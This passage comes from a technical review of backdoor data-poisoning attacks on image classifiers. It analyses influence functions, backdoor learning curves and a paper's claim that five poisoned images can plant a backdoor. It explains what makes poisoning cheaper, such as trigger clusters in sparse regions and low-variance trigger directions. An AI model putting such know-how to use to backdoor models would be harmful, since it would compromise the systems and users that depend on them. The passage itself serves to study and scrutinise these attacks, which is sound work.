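Moving the class means from ±2 to ±3 makes each relabelling move the boundary about eleven times as far. This supports the idea that a model is easier to disturb when few examples lie near its boundary, but not the idea that the relabelled examples must lie there. With means at ±3, relabelling an example at the midpoint moves the boundary by 0.0032, and so does relabelling a typical left-hand example at −3. Relabelling the typical example also lowers the slope w by about 0.3, while relabelling the midpoint example leaves w unchanged, so the typical example shifts the parameters about sixteen times as far in total. Five relabelled examples would still move the boundary by only 0.016 when the classes lie 6 apart, so something other than an ordinary shift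 of the boundary must explain how five poisoned examples can capture nearly every triggered image.

Regularisation limits these shifts. The usual form penalises large weights by adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the curvatures in the two-parameter example rise from 0.1 to 0.11 and from 0.001 to 0.011. The shifts become 0.00018 and 0.0018, so the ratio between them falls from a hundred to ten. Relabelling one example can then move the parameters by at most ‖x‖/(Nλ), even in a direction that the data don't constrain at all. The penalty also keeps weights small, which makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, so the examples themselves contribute more curvature.

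### What could make a boundary example ten times as influential

Feng and colleagues compare a margin sample with an interior point "of equal norm". For logistic regression on fixed features, the identity above then implies that the two gradient changes have the same length, so any difference in how far the parameters move must come from direction. A tenfold ratio therefore requires the margin sample to point more towards directions of low curvature.

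The paper's derivation doesn't produce the tenfold ratio either. It adds up the gradients of the falsely labelled examples, which for logistic regression would make a boundary example half as strong as an interior one. The bound on total drift uses one upper limit for every example's gradient and the smallest curvature in any direction, so it is the same for boundary and interior examples. The paper also argues that the drift stays small because the boundary band is nearly empty, but in the formula an empty band lowers the curvature and makes the drift larger. The paper states the ratio in its introduction and gives no table or experiment to support it.

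It could still be true of the networks they trained, because a slight tilt is enough. The example of length 1 that points along the first axis shifts the parameters by 0.0002. If it is turned by about six degrees, so that a tenth of its length lies along the second axis, its length is still 1 but the shift is 0.002, ten times as large. Features between classes may well be tilted this way, since clean images seldom land there. Attackers who use low-variance triggers exploit the same effect on purpose.

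Alternatively, the comparison may have involved correct labels. A correctly labelled example on the boundary has a gradient of 0.5 times its length, and one with a margin of 3 has 0.047 times its length. The ratio is 10.5, close to an order of magnitude, and would come from the margin alone. But it would describe the effect of reweighting or removing clean examples and would be little guide to the effect of false labels. Koh and Liang describe the same dependence, noting that examples with high training loss have more influence.

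In a whole network, relabelling an example also moves the earlier layers. For two classes, it changes the example's gradient by exactly minus the gradient of its score with respect to all the parameters, and p cancels as before. Scores for unusual images may be more sensitive to the early layers than scores for typical ones, which would again produce a larger shift that is not directly due to the margin. Separating these explanations would require relabelling examples with different margins but similar gradients, similarly placed relative to the Hessian.

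### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, extended the same mathematics from one example to a whole set of poisoned examples and compared the results with trained models. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a weight β, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully counted), and found the best parameters at each β. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the target class, as β rises. If the loss drops early, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight.

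The slope of this curve at β = 0 equals the sum of the influences of every poisoned training example on every triggered test example. One can calculate it from a clean model, without training on the poisons. Cinà and colleagues rescale it as

slope = −(2/π) arctan(∂L/∂β),

which lies between −1 and 1. Here L is the loss on triggered test inputs. A slope near 0 means that the model hardly responds to the poisons, and a slope near 1 means that it responds very fast.

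Most of the experiments used convex learners, whose bowl-shaped loss has no misleading local minima, so the derivation applies. The learners were logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and linear and nonlinear support vector machines. Each separated two classes, such as sevens and ones in MNIST, airplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, or tench and trucks in Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. Each pair had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. A pretrained network supplied the features for the photographs. The trigger was a small patch in a corner or, for Imagenette, a faint pattern over the whole image.

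A larger share of poison made the curves steeper. Cinà and colleagues tried 1%, 10% and 20%, and in models flexible enough to learn both tasks, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant. The curves also steepened when they enlarged the trigger patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 on CIFAR-10, and when they made the Imagenette pattern more visible. The model's complexity, which they varied mainly through regularisation, also mattered. Weakly regularised models learned the backdoor quickly and needed only a small share of poison, while strongly regularised ones learned it slowly. In nonlinear support vector machines, a setting that made the decision boundary smoother also flattened the curves, but it raised the loss on clean test images.

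They found settings between the extremes at which a model classified clean images accurately and the backdoor mostly failed. They explain this by the weights each task requires. In the linear models, the weights grew as β rose, and in an MNIST example the new large weights were in the corner where the trigger was. A penalty on large weights discourages this solution, which the clean task doesn't need. Digits five and two were an exception among the linear results, because the clean model was already complex and didn't have to become more so. Flexible nonlinear models could learn the backdoor with little change in the size of their weights.

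One study used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected a model's prediction on a given test image. Many of the seven contained the backdoor trigger when the model was complex, but not when it was simple.

These results fit the formula well, since regularisation raises the curvature and each poisoned example then moves the parameters less. The safe settings are a limited remedy, though. Larger or more visible triggers shrank the range of settings that worked, and Cinà and colleagues accept a small loss of accuracy. The lowest share they tested, 1%, is about 15 of 1,500 images, a hundred times the 0.01% rate that Feng and colleagues use. The paper is also inconsistent about linear classifiers, since it puts their safe region among "low-regularized" models while its argument, other results and conclusion all favour strong regularisation.

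For deep networks, the slope was a poor guide. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on all ten Imagenette classes. The analytical slope was unstable, so they estimated it by comparing the loss at β = 0 with the loss at a small positive β (0.01 in the table). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network | Poison rate | Epochs | Slope | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
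|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 0.9955 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 0.9986 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 0.9987 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 0.9965 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 0.9966 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 0.9992 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 0.9992 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

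Tripling the poison rate more than doubled the success rate of the ten-epoch ResNet-18 but did not change its slope. The rescaling is part of the problem, because it squeezes all steep slopes towards 1. A value of 0.9955 corresponds to a raw slope of about 140, and 0.9992 to one of about 800. But the rescaling can't explain why two very different success rates come with the same slope. The success rates do agree with the convex results, since they rise with the poison rate, the number of epochs and the size of the network.

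### Large changes, groups and nearly separable data

The derivation assumes the shift is small enough that the curvature stays constant. This is reasonable for a few relabelled examples in the dataset with means at ±3. If we hold the slope w fixed and relabel 50 examples, the formula gives a boundary shift of 0.161, and solving the equation exactly gives about 0.156. For 500 examples, the formula gives 1.6, but the true shift is only about 0.86. The gap arises because more examples lie close to the boundary as it approaches the left-hand class, and they add curvature that the formula leaves out.

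A similar failure occurs when the classes barely overlap. At ±4, p(1 − p) sums to only 1.2 over the whole dataset, which is less than the total from five examples on the boundary, so the estimated effect of a single label is no longer small. If some line separates the training examples perfectly and there is no regularisation, the logistic regression loss has no minimum at finite weights. The weights keep growing, p(1 − p) goes to zero for every example, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The effect of one relabelled example then depends on the regularisation or on when training stops. Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly, so this is close to the usual case.

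Groups of examples raise a further problem, because the formula just adds up their individual effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed many kinds of groups from real datasets. The estimated effects correlated well with the actual ones but were often far off in size. They also showed that this correlation depends on properties of the data and does not always hold.

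Even for logistic regression, influence estimates tend to be too small when there are many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace this to the Hessian. Removing an example also removes the curvature that the example supplied, so the remaining data hold the parameters less firmly than the formula assumes. Their correction divides the estimate by 1 − h, where

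h = p(1 − p) xᵀ(NH)⁻¹x

is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example itself provides. If h is 0.5, the uncorrected estimate is half of what it should be. In one test they put a mislabelled car among 9,600 images of cars and trucks, each described by 2,048 features, and estimated what removing it would do to the model's score for that car. The standard estimates were mostly too small, and the corrected ones lay much closer to the results of retraining. With fewer images than features, the standard estimates became accurate only under strong regularisation.

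Relabelling an example, unlike removing it, leaves the curvature unchanged, because the weight p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the label. The standard formula therefore needs no leverage correction. Adding a poisoned example adds curvature, so the formula overstates its effect by a factor of about 1 + h, whereas it understates the effect of removing an example. This matters for poisons with a very unusual feature, since they may provide most of the curvature in that feature's direction.

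*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) also works out how the error grows for logistic regression with bell-shaped features. It considers removing k of N examples from a model with d parameters, where k and d are both much smaller than the square root of N. When d is well above k, the average error is of the order of k^(1/2) d^(3/2) / N², ignoring logarithmic factors. The shift itself is typically of the order of (kd)^(1/2) / N, so the relative error is about d/N. For 20 parameters and 50,000 examples, that is 0.04%. The theorem doesn't cover d as large as N, but the same expression would then give an error about as large as the shift, which is broadly what the paper's experiments show.

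### Reliability in deep networks

Neural networks violate these assumptions. Their loss has many minima, the Hessian at the end of training may have zero or negative curvature in some directions, and people often stop training before reaching any minimum. Early results were still encouraging. For a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in a test image's loss. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

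Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The estimates' accuracy also depended on the amount of regularisation and on which test images the researchers chose.

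Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with the change under three procedures: retraining from the original random weights, training the finished network further, and letting the network change its fit to the deleted example while penalising changes in its other predictions or its weights. The table gives the correlations on MNIST.

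| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the trained weights | Constrained change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions per network, most of the correlations in the first two columns are indistinguishable from zero. The mismatch came mainly from three differences between the formula and real retraining. A network retrained from random weights may settle in a different minimum from before. The "damping" added to make the Hessian invertible acts as a penalty for moving away from the current weights. And if a network hasn't finished training, further training changes it whether or not an example is missing. The straight-line approximation caused much less error when a single example was removed, though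 its error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the data. For regularised logistic regression, all the errors were small.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining from scratch. That is reasonable if the aim is to find mislabelled examples. It helps less with backdoors, because a victim who trains from scratch on poisoned data matches the first column, where the estimates were least accurate. An estimate that a boundary example shifts a deep network ten times as far would therefore still need to be checked by retraining, preferably with several poisons and many random starts.

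### Language models

The newest studies apply influence functions to language models, where the Hessian is too large to compute and researchers must approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on GPT-2-style models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked the two names in a certain fact. They then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. If influence estimates work, the removed sentences should rank among the most influential for these questions.

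The methods often failed to rank the right sentences highest. For the largest model, the best method filled up to 86% of the top ten places with the right sentences for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only about 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model with "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rankings depend on chance.

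In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that support a grammatical pattern without containing it. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, removing the most influential of these sentences lowered a model's accuracy more than removing the same number at random, across 15 patterns. The influence rankings therefore carry information about training. But Dai and colleagues interpret a score as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, and warn against reading it as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence.

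A common test at this scale changes much more of the training data than a few poisons would. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on a different half of the data, and checks whether the summed influence scores correctly rank the versions by loss. A method can do well on this test without getting the effect of any single example right. Sindlinger et al. and Dai et al. also normalise their scores so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate. The normalised scores can rank training sentences, but they no longer measure how far each one moves the parameters, which is the quantity in Feng et al.'s claim.

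## The argument that a few relabelled points can shift the boundary

Feng and colleagues use the influence formula to make a larger claim than the tenfold ratio. Suppose an attacker relabels k examples from the boundary band between two classes as the target class. According to their Proposition 1, the share of the band that the retrained model fails to assign to the target class falls exponentially as k grows, while clean accuracy drops only in proportion to k/N. If the constants are reasonable, this would explain the five-image puzzle.

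Most of the algebra is right, but the small number that protects clean accuracy also limits what the poisons can achieve, and five poisons can achieve very little.

### What the proof assumes

| Premise | Exact form | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Linear last layer | The score of class c is w_c · z, with the constant b_c folded into the weights | Converts a change in weights into a change in scores |
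| Bounded features and gradients | No feature vector is longer than R, and no example's gradient is longer than G | Limits the effect of any one example |
| Strongly convex loss | At the clean optimum, the curvature is at least λ in every direction | Limits the total shift in the weights |
| Density condition | At most a share νt of clean examples have margins within t of zero | Limits the loss of clean accuracy |
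| Independent contributions | The total shift is the sum of k independent shifts of limited size, one per poison | Produces the exponential |

Nearly every classification network has a linear last layer, and assuming the bounds R and G is harmless unless they need to be small. Strong convexity is much more restrictive. Ordinary deep networks don't satisfy it, and Feng and colleagues call it "a strong assumption". It does hold for a last layer trained alone on fixed features with a penalty on large weights, so the proof is in effect about that model. The proposition also lets the features change along with the weights, but the proof calculates every new score from the old features.

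Treating the effects of poisoned points as independent is reasonable within the influence approximation, but less so once the model retrains. In two-class logistic regression, a poisoned point's pull is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the false label. If earlier poisoned points have raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, the next one in the same place pulls only a fifth as hard as the first did.

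### How far k poisons can move the weights

The influence formula estimates the shift as −H⁻¹g/N, where g is now the sum of the k poisons' gradients. That sum is at most kG long, and the curvature is at least λ, so

‖Δθ‖ ≤ kG/(Nλ) = ρ.

The published version has an extra factor for the learning rate, which drops out if training reaches the optimum.

With k = 5, N = 50,000, λ = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the drift ρ is at most 0.001. Each score changes by at most Rρ, or 0.001, and the gap between two scores by at most 2Rρ, or 0.002. Five poisoned points can therefore change the model's answer only for inputs with margins below 0.002. The typical stop sign in the two-sign picture had a margin of 3. In the dataset with class means at ±3, the strip of inputs with margins this small contains 0.15 examples on average, out of 50,000.

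The density constant ν does not appear in ρ, so the bound is the same whether the band is empty or crowded. The proof uses density only later, to show that the attack preserves clean accuracy. A sparse band therefore helps explain why such an attack might go unnoticed, but it does not make the attack stronger.

The bound also inherits the weaknesses of the influence formula. In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) found that for networks with far more parameters than training examples, the standard method of computing influence is inaccurate under weak regularisation, and its accuracy depends on how dense the data are around the training example. The method is therefore poorly suited to comparing an example from a sparse band with one from a crowded interior.

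### Why failure falls exponentially, and when

Consider a point z in the band whose target-class score is at most ε below the score of its own class. Each poison changes this difference by some amount, its *pull* on z. No pull is larger than a constant B in either direction, and Feng and colleagues state that the attack is "constructed so that" the average pull μ is positive. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result showing that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities rarely strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that the k pulls add up to less than half of the expected total, kμ/2, with a probability of at most

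exp(−kμ²/(8B²)).

Otherwise they add up to at least kμ/2, and if that exceeds ε, the model assigns z to the target class.

This step measures ε in scores, but the definition of the band measures it by distance from the two class means. The two measures agree only if the classifier assigns every input to the nearest mean. Defining the band by scores would easily fix this mismatch.

The assumption that the average pull is positive matters more, because the conclusion depends on it and nobody has derived it. In two-class logistic regression on fixed features, adding a poison with features x′ changes the score at z by (1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹x′/N. This is positive when z equals x′, so a poison raises the target score of inputs that resemble it. But the band extends indefinitely parallel to the boundary, and the sign can change elsewhere in it. For example, if the dataset with means at ±3 is given a second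 coordinate that has variance 1 and is unrelated to the class, a poison at (0, 4) raises the target score at its own position. At (0, −4), which is also in the middle of the band, it lowers the target score by 15/17 as much. The pull is negative wherever the second coordinate is below −0.25, which is about 40% of the clean data in the band.

The proposition therefore does not hold across the whole band, though poisons do attract the inputs that land close to them. This is enough for a backdoor, provided the triggered test inputs land where the poisons did.

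A bigger obstacle is how little one poison can change the gap between two scores. By the drift bound, the change is at most 2RG/(Nλ), or 0.0004 with the numbers above. To overcome a margin of m, an attacker therefore needs at least mNλ/(2RG) poisons, a minimum that grows in proportion to N.

| Margin to overcome | Fewest poisons, N = 50,000 | Fewest poisons, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | 100 |
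| 0.02 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 150,000 |

So the exponential applies only after k has passed a threshold that depends on the poison rate. Below the threshold, the proof guarantees nothing.

Even above it, the failure probability falls slowly as poisons are added. The proposition gives that probability as O(e^(−k)), which would be about 0.00005 for ten poisons if the hidden constant were 1. But the average pull μ can't exceed the maximum pull B, so the bound in the proof is never lower than e^(−k/8). In that best case, the proof guarantees a success rate of only 46% for five poisons and 71% for ten, and guaranteeing 95% takes 24 poisons. If the average pull is half the maximum, it takes 96 poisons. A real attack can do better than the guarantee, but the calculation does not show that five or ten poisons should be enough.

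The exponential curve is also somewhat at odds with the attack, which tries to give all triggered images nearly the same features. If it does, the poisons pull almost equally hard and triggered test inputs have almost equal margins. With pulls of 0.0004 and margins of 0.0015, three poisons would capture no triggered inputs and four would capture all of them. The success rate should therefore jump at some value of k instead of approaching 100% exponentially.

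Measurements on convex models also give larger numbers than five. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) used influence estimates to search for the fewest label changes that would reverse a single prediction. They trained regularised logistic regressions, which satisfy the convexity premise, on loan records and several kinds of text. Changing fewer than 2% of the training labels was often enough. That means fewer than about 193 labels in their hate-speech dataset of 9,632 sentences, and it would mean fewer than 1,000 in a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

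Some predictions could be reversed with far fewer changes, including a few that the model had made with high confidence. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the hate-speech sentences, correcting just one of them could fix a wrong prediction. They write in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" reverse a prediction, but in the cases where their method proposed a set of labels to change, retraining reversed the prediction only 51% to 87% of the time. Each set was also meant to reverse only one prediction, whereas a backdoor has to work on thousands of inputs.

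### The bound on clean accuracy is also a bound on the attack

The last step of the proof bounds the new errors on clean inputs. Their margins also fall by at most 2Rρ, so a correctly classified example can become misclassified only if its margin was smaller than that. By the density condition, at most a share 2νRρ of the clean data has a margin that small.

As written, the step leaves out errors the model made before the attack. The density condition covers only margins close to zero, but the proof applies it to every margin below 2Rρ, including large negative ones. The bound therefore holds for the number of new errors but not for the total. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, about 9% of clean CIFAR-10 images were misclassified anyway.

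The proof uses the same quantity, 2Rρ, for clean and triggered inputs. When it is tiny, clean accuracy is safe, but the poisons can't capture anything outside a tiny strip. As it grows, the poisons can capture more, and the guarantee for clean accuracy weakens at the same rate. The table shows this for five poisons among 50,000 examples. It varies only the minimum curvature and holds ν at 0.0015, the value for the dataset with means at ±3.

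| Minimum curvature λ | Largest drift ρ | Largest margin that can flip | Most new errors among 50,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.0002 | 0.5 | 1 | 75 |

The bottom row is the most favourable to the boundary explanation. With very low curvature and almost no examples near the boundary, five poisoned points might flip inputs with margins up to 1 while lowering clean accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points. But these figures are upper limits, and the typical example in this dataset has a margin of 18. Triggered inputs would already have to be near the boundary for the poisoned points to have any effect.

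### Ways around the limit

The limit comes from averaging the loss over N examples, which gives each poison a weight of 1/N, but some learners don't average in this way. In the support vector machine that He and colleagues analysed, a single poisoned example shifts the boundary by a fixed distance however large the clean dataset grows, as long as a straight line can still separate the classes with the poison included. Adding clean examples doesn't dilute the poison, because the boundary must classify every example correctly, including the poisoned one. Networks trained until they fit every label may resemble this machine more than a learner that minimises a strongly regularised average loss.

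Results from larger datasets also conflict with the 1/N rule. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports backdoors in models that learn to match pictures with captions. Poisoning 300 examples worked about equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million, although under the rule each poisoned example would have had a sixtieth of the influence in the larger set. With 75 poisoned examples, the success rate stayed high in training sets of up to a million and declined at two and three million.

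The limit also may not apply if training changes the network's features. The proof assumes they are fixed, but when a victim trains the whole network, its early layers may learn to detect the trigger and give triggered images a large feature component that the clean model would not have computed. The clean model's margins are then a poor guide to which inputs the poisons can make the network misclassify.

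Sparsity can help an attacker without any of this. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) considers an ideal classifier that makes the best possible prediction at every point, given unlimited data. If a share π of the data is poisoned and none of the clean data at a given point belong to the target class, the classifier chooses that class there when the density of the triggered data is more than (1 − π)/π times that of the clean data. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the ratio has to exceed 9,999. An attacker can achieve this by clustering triggered inputs tightly where clean ones are rare. In the dataset with means at ±3, five poisoned points within 0.01 of the midpoint would outnumber the four or so clean examples there.

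This is a better argument for sparse regions than Proposition 1, because density does affect the strength of the attack. It is not specific to the boundary, though, since the outskirts of a class work just as well if they are equally empty. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), which derives bounds for finite datasets, concludes that attacks are more successful when the trigger moves inputs further from the clean data. The argument also assumes an ideal classifier that can change its answer in one tiny region and nowhere else, and it is unclear how closely a network trained on five poisoned examples can imitate that.

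### Where triggered inputs land

Proposition 1 leaves one clear way for the attack to succeed, which is for the triggered inputs to lie in the thin strip already. Proposition 2 is meant to show that they do. It states that the trigger moves the features of images of any class into a compact cluster that lies in the boundary band of every pair of classes.

The argument requires that the class means point in different directions, that the triggered features fit inside a ball of small radius r, and that the ball's centre lies within a small distance κ of the midpoint plane between every pair of class means. It follows that every triggered feature lies within κ + r of every midpoint plane.

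The proof applies the triangle inequality once to show that if the centre is close to a plane and a point is close to the centre, the point is close to the plane. It does not use the condition on the directions of the class means. The proposition assumes that the centre lies between the classes, which is the hard part to establish, so it assumes almost everything it concludes. Feng and colleagues argue that a trigger prepared on images of many classes should not favour any one of them, so the cluster should end up somewhere neutral. That is plausible but unproven. Compactness does not determine where the cluster lies, since a ball of radius 0.1 is equally compact around the midpoint of two classes and around one of their means.

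The condition on the radius has some support because the attack tries to make the cluster compact. But the bound in the proof covers only the images used to prepare the trigger, and it loosens as their number grows. To extend the bound to new images, the paper uses a result about averages, although the radius depends on the single most distant image. The paper reports a check that the radius was small, but gives no values for the radius or κ.

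Being in all the bands at once also only weakly constrains where the cluster lies. A point on every midpoint plane is equally far from all the class means, which for ten classes imposes nine independent conditions. The features of a ResNet-18 have 512 coordinates, so the cluster can still lie anywhere along 503 dimensions. In the two-sign picture, the point (0, 100) is just as much in the band as (0, 0), although it is far from both signs. A cluster like that would be very easy to separate from the clean data, but more because it is far from the data than because it is close to the boundary.

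### The results at 0.01%

The attack worked in nearly every test that Feng and colleagues report. They attacked three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13) and three transformers (ViT, SimpleViT and CCT), which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The poison rate was always 0.01%. They varied how much the attacker knew about the victim's network and data, and tried both false and true labels. The table gives the range of results for each combination of dataset and network type.

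| Dataset | Networks | Attack success | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 94.3–100% | −1.9 to +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformers | 88.1–99.9% | −1.1 to +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 99.3–100% | −3.6 to +0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformers | 87.4–100% | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional | 98.9–100% | −7.6 to −2.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Transformers | 90.7–100% | −1.5 to −0.1 |

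Success was below 90% in only two of the 108 combinations. True labels worked almost as well as false ones, although clean-label attacks usually need more poison. This fits the idea of a compact cluster. If the trigger sends every image to the same place, a poisoned image's position doesn't depend on its original class, so it hardly matters whether the label was true.

The effect of the attacker's knowledge is harder to reconcile with the boundary explanation. Knowing the victim's architecture and data should help an attacker place features near the victim's boundary. That knowledge helped against the transformers but not against the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where success ranged from 94.3% to 99.9% with full knowledge and from 99.0% to 100% with the least knowledge.

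The losses on TinyImageNet fit the linear bound poorly. The poison rate is the same as on CIFAR-10, so with the constants used above, 2Rρ is again 0.002. A loss of 5 points would require ν to be at least 25, which means that as many as 5% of clean images could have margins within 0.002 of zero. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so its boundaries are probably more crowded than those of CIFAR-10, but crowded boundaries contradict the premise of the attack. Weaker curvature would allow a larger drift, which contradicts the claim that clean accuracy is safe. The paper's introduction gives the loss as under 0.5%, which its own TinyImageNet results contradict.

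Something other than the poison may have caused the 7.6-point loss in accuracy. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, poisoned 100 TinyImageNet images, ten times as many, with a standard blended trigger. Averaged over five runs, their ResNet-18 classified between 64.42% and 64.98% of clean images correctly, depending on how they chose the images to poison, compared with 64.45% without an attack. Feng and colleagues report single figures with no measure of variation between runs, and several of their models became more accurate after poisoning, by up to 1.2 points, so differences of about a point may be noise. The 7.6-point loss is too large to be noise and may reflect different training conditions for the clean and poisoned models, though Feng and colleagues don't explain it.

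### Comparison with earlier attacks

On CIFAR-10 at the same 0.01% poison rate, Feng and colleagues report 99.0% success for their attack and 39.1% for Narcissus, the best of the earlier ones. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, most earlier attacks had a success rate below 1%. Feng and colleagues describe their poison rate as an order of magnitude below that of the strongest earlier methods, but their own list shows that Narcissus needs 0.05%, five times as much. They also state that earlier methods typically need a poison rate of at least 1%, but only three of the nine on the list do.

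Their 7% threshold for BadNets looks far too high. The BadNets trigger reached 99.9% success in tests by He and colleagues with 100 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images poisoned, or 0.2%. Yang, Chen and colleagues poisoned only 20 random images, or 0.04%, and averaged 81.22% success with BadNets and 87.30% with the blended trigger. When they chose the 20 images to represent the full variety of the clean data, BadNets reached 98.32%. Details such as trigger size and training schedule can change these figures, and random selection was unreliable, with success falling to about 45% for one target class. Still, reducing the number of poisoned images from 20 to five is a much smaller advance than reducing it from the 3,500 implied by the 7% threshold.

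Other attacks have worked with similarly few poisoned images by different methods. *WPDA* (2024) describes a trigger hidden in the frequency content of an image and compares it with seven earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. With two poisoned images, the best of the seven succeeded 12.36% of the time on one network and 10.19% on another, while the new attack succeeded 98.12% of the time. Its design does not rely on a boundary band, so backdoors that use this few poisoned images don't require one.

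### The experiment that would test the theory

Feng and colleagues describe one experiment that bears directly on Proposition 1. According to their introduction, the probability that the model assigns all points in the band to the target class rose almost log-linearly with the number of poisons from the band, and five to ten poisons raised it above 95%. The abstract presents this exponential relationship as confirmed, but neither the evaluation nor the appendices include the curve, its data or a description of the set-up. All the published results use one poison rate, so they show that five poisons can work but not how success depends on k.

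The two ablation experiments by Feng and colleagues don't fill the gap in the argument. In one, strengthening the trigger raised success from a modest level to almost 100%, which nearly any theory of backdoors would predict. Seddik and Seddik, for example, define a *budget curve*, the smallest trigger strength that achieves a chosen success rate at each poison share, without using a boundary band. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) even proves that for regularised linear classifiers, which are simpler models, success peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines. In the other ablation, Feng and colleagues varied how much data the attacker had for preparing the trigger, from 5% to 20% of the size of the training set. Success was mostly above 90% even at 5%.

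Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the 0.01% results, although the authors have released their code. The nearest outside evidence concerns images before attackers add a trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested whether it helps to poison the images with the smallest margins, using four attacks on two datasets. At a poison rate of 1%, choosing these images worked about as well as random selection and generally better than choosing those with the lowest confidence or the most uncertain predictions. At 10%, the choice made little difference. *BackdoorBench* describes finding a method that reliably beats random selection as an open problem.

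Yang, Chen and colleagues also tried a selection rule that minimises the largest distance from any image to its nearest selected image, and so tends to pick isolated images. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, this rule averaged about 51%, well below the 81% for random images, and varied widely between runs. Poisoning images from sparse regions therefore seems to weaken the attack, at least when the trigger is an ordinary patch. The attack by Feng and colleagues could still benefit if the trigger moves images into a sparse region, but that depends on the trigger's direction as well as on where the boundary lies.

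## Triggers in directions that clean data hardly uses

In the two-sign picture, the backdoor worked even though the sticker moved stop signs parallel to the decision boundary and no closer to it. Cases like this motivate the main alternative to the boundary explanation, which is that a trigger needs few poisoned examples when it lies along a low-variance direction, one in which clean inputs hardly differ. A model can put a large weight on such a direction while its scores for clean inputs stay almost the same, so the clean examples do little to keep that weight small.

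### One poisoned example in an unused direction

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues work through the extreme case in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. A linear classifier with weights w gives an input x the score w · x. It predicts class +1 if the score is at least zero and class −1 otherwise. Training minimises the regularised hinge loss,

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w · x)),

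where y is the label, +1 or −1. An example stops contributing once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. A larger C gives more importance to fitting the examples and less to keeping the weights small.

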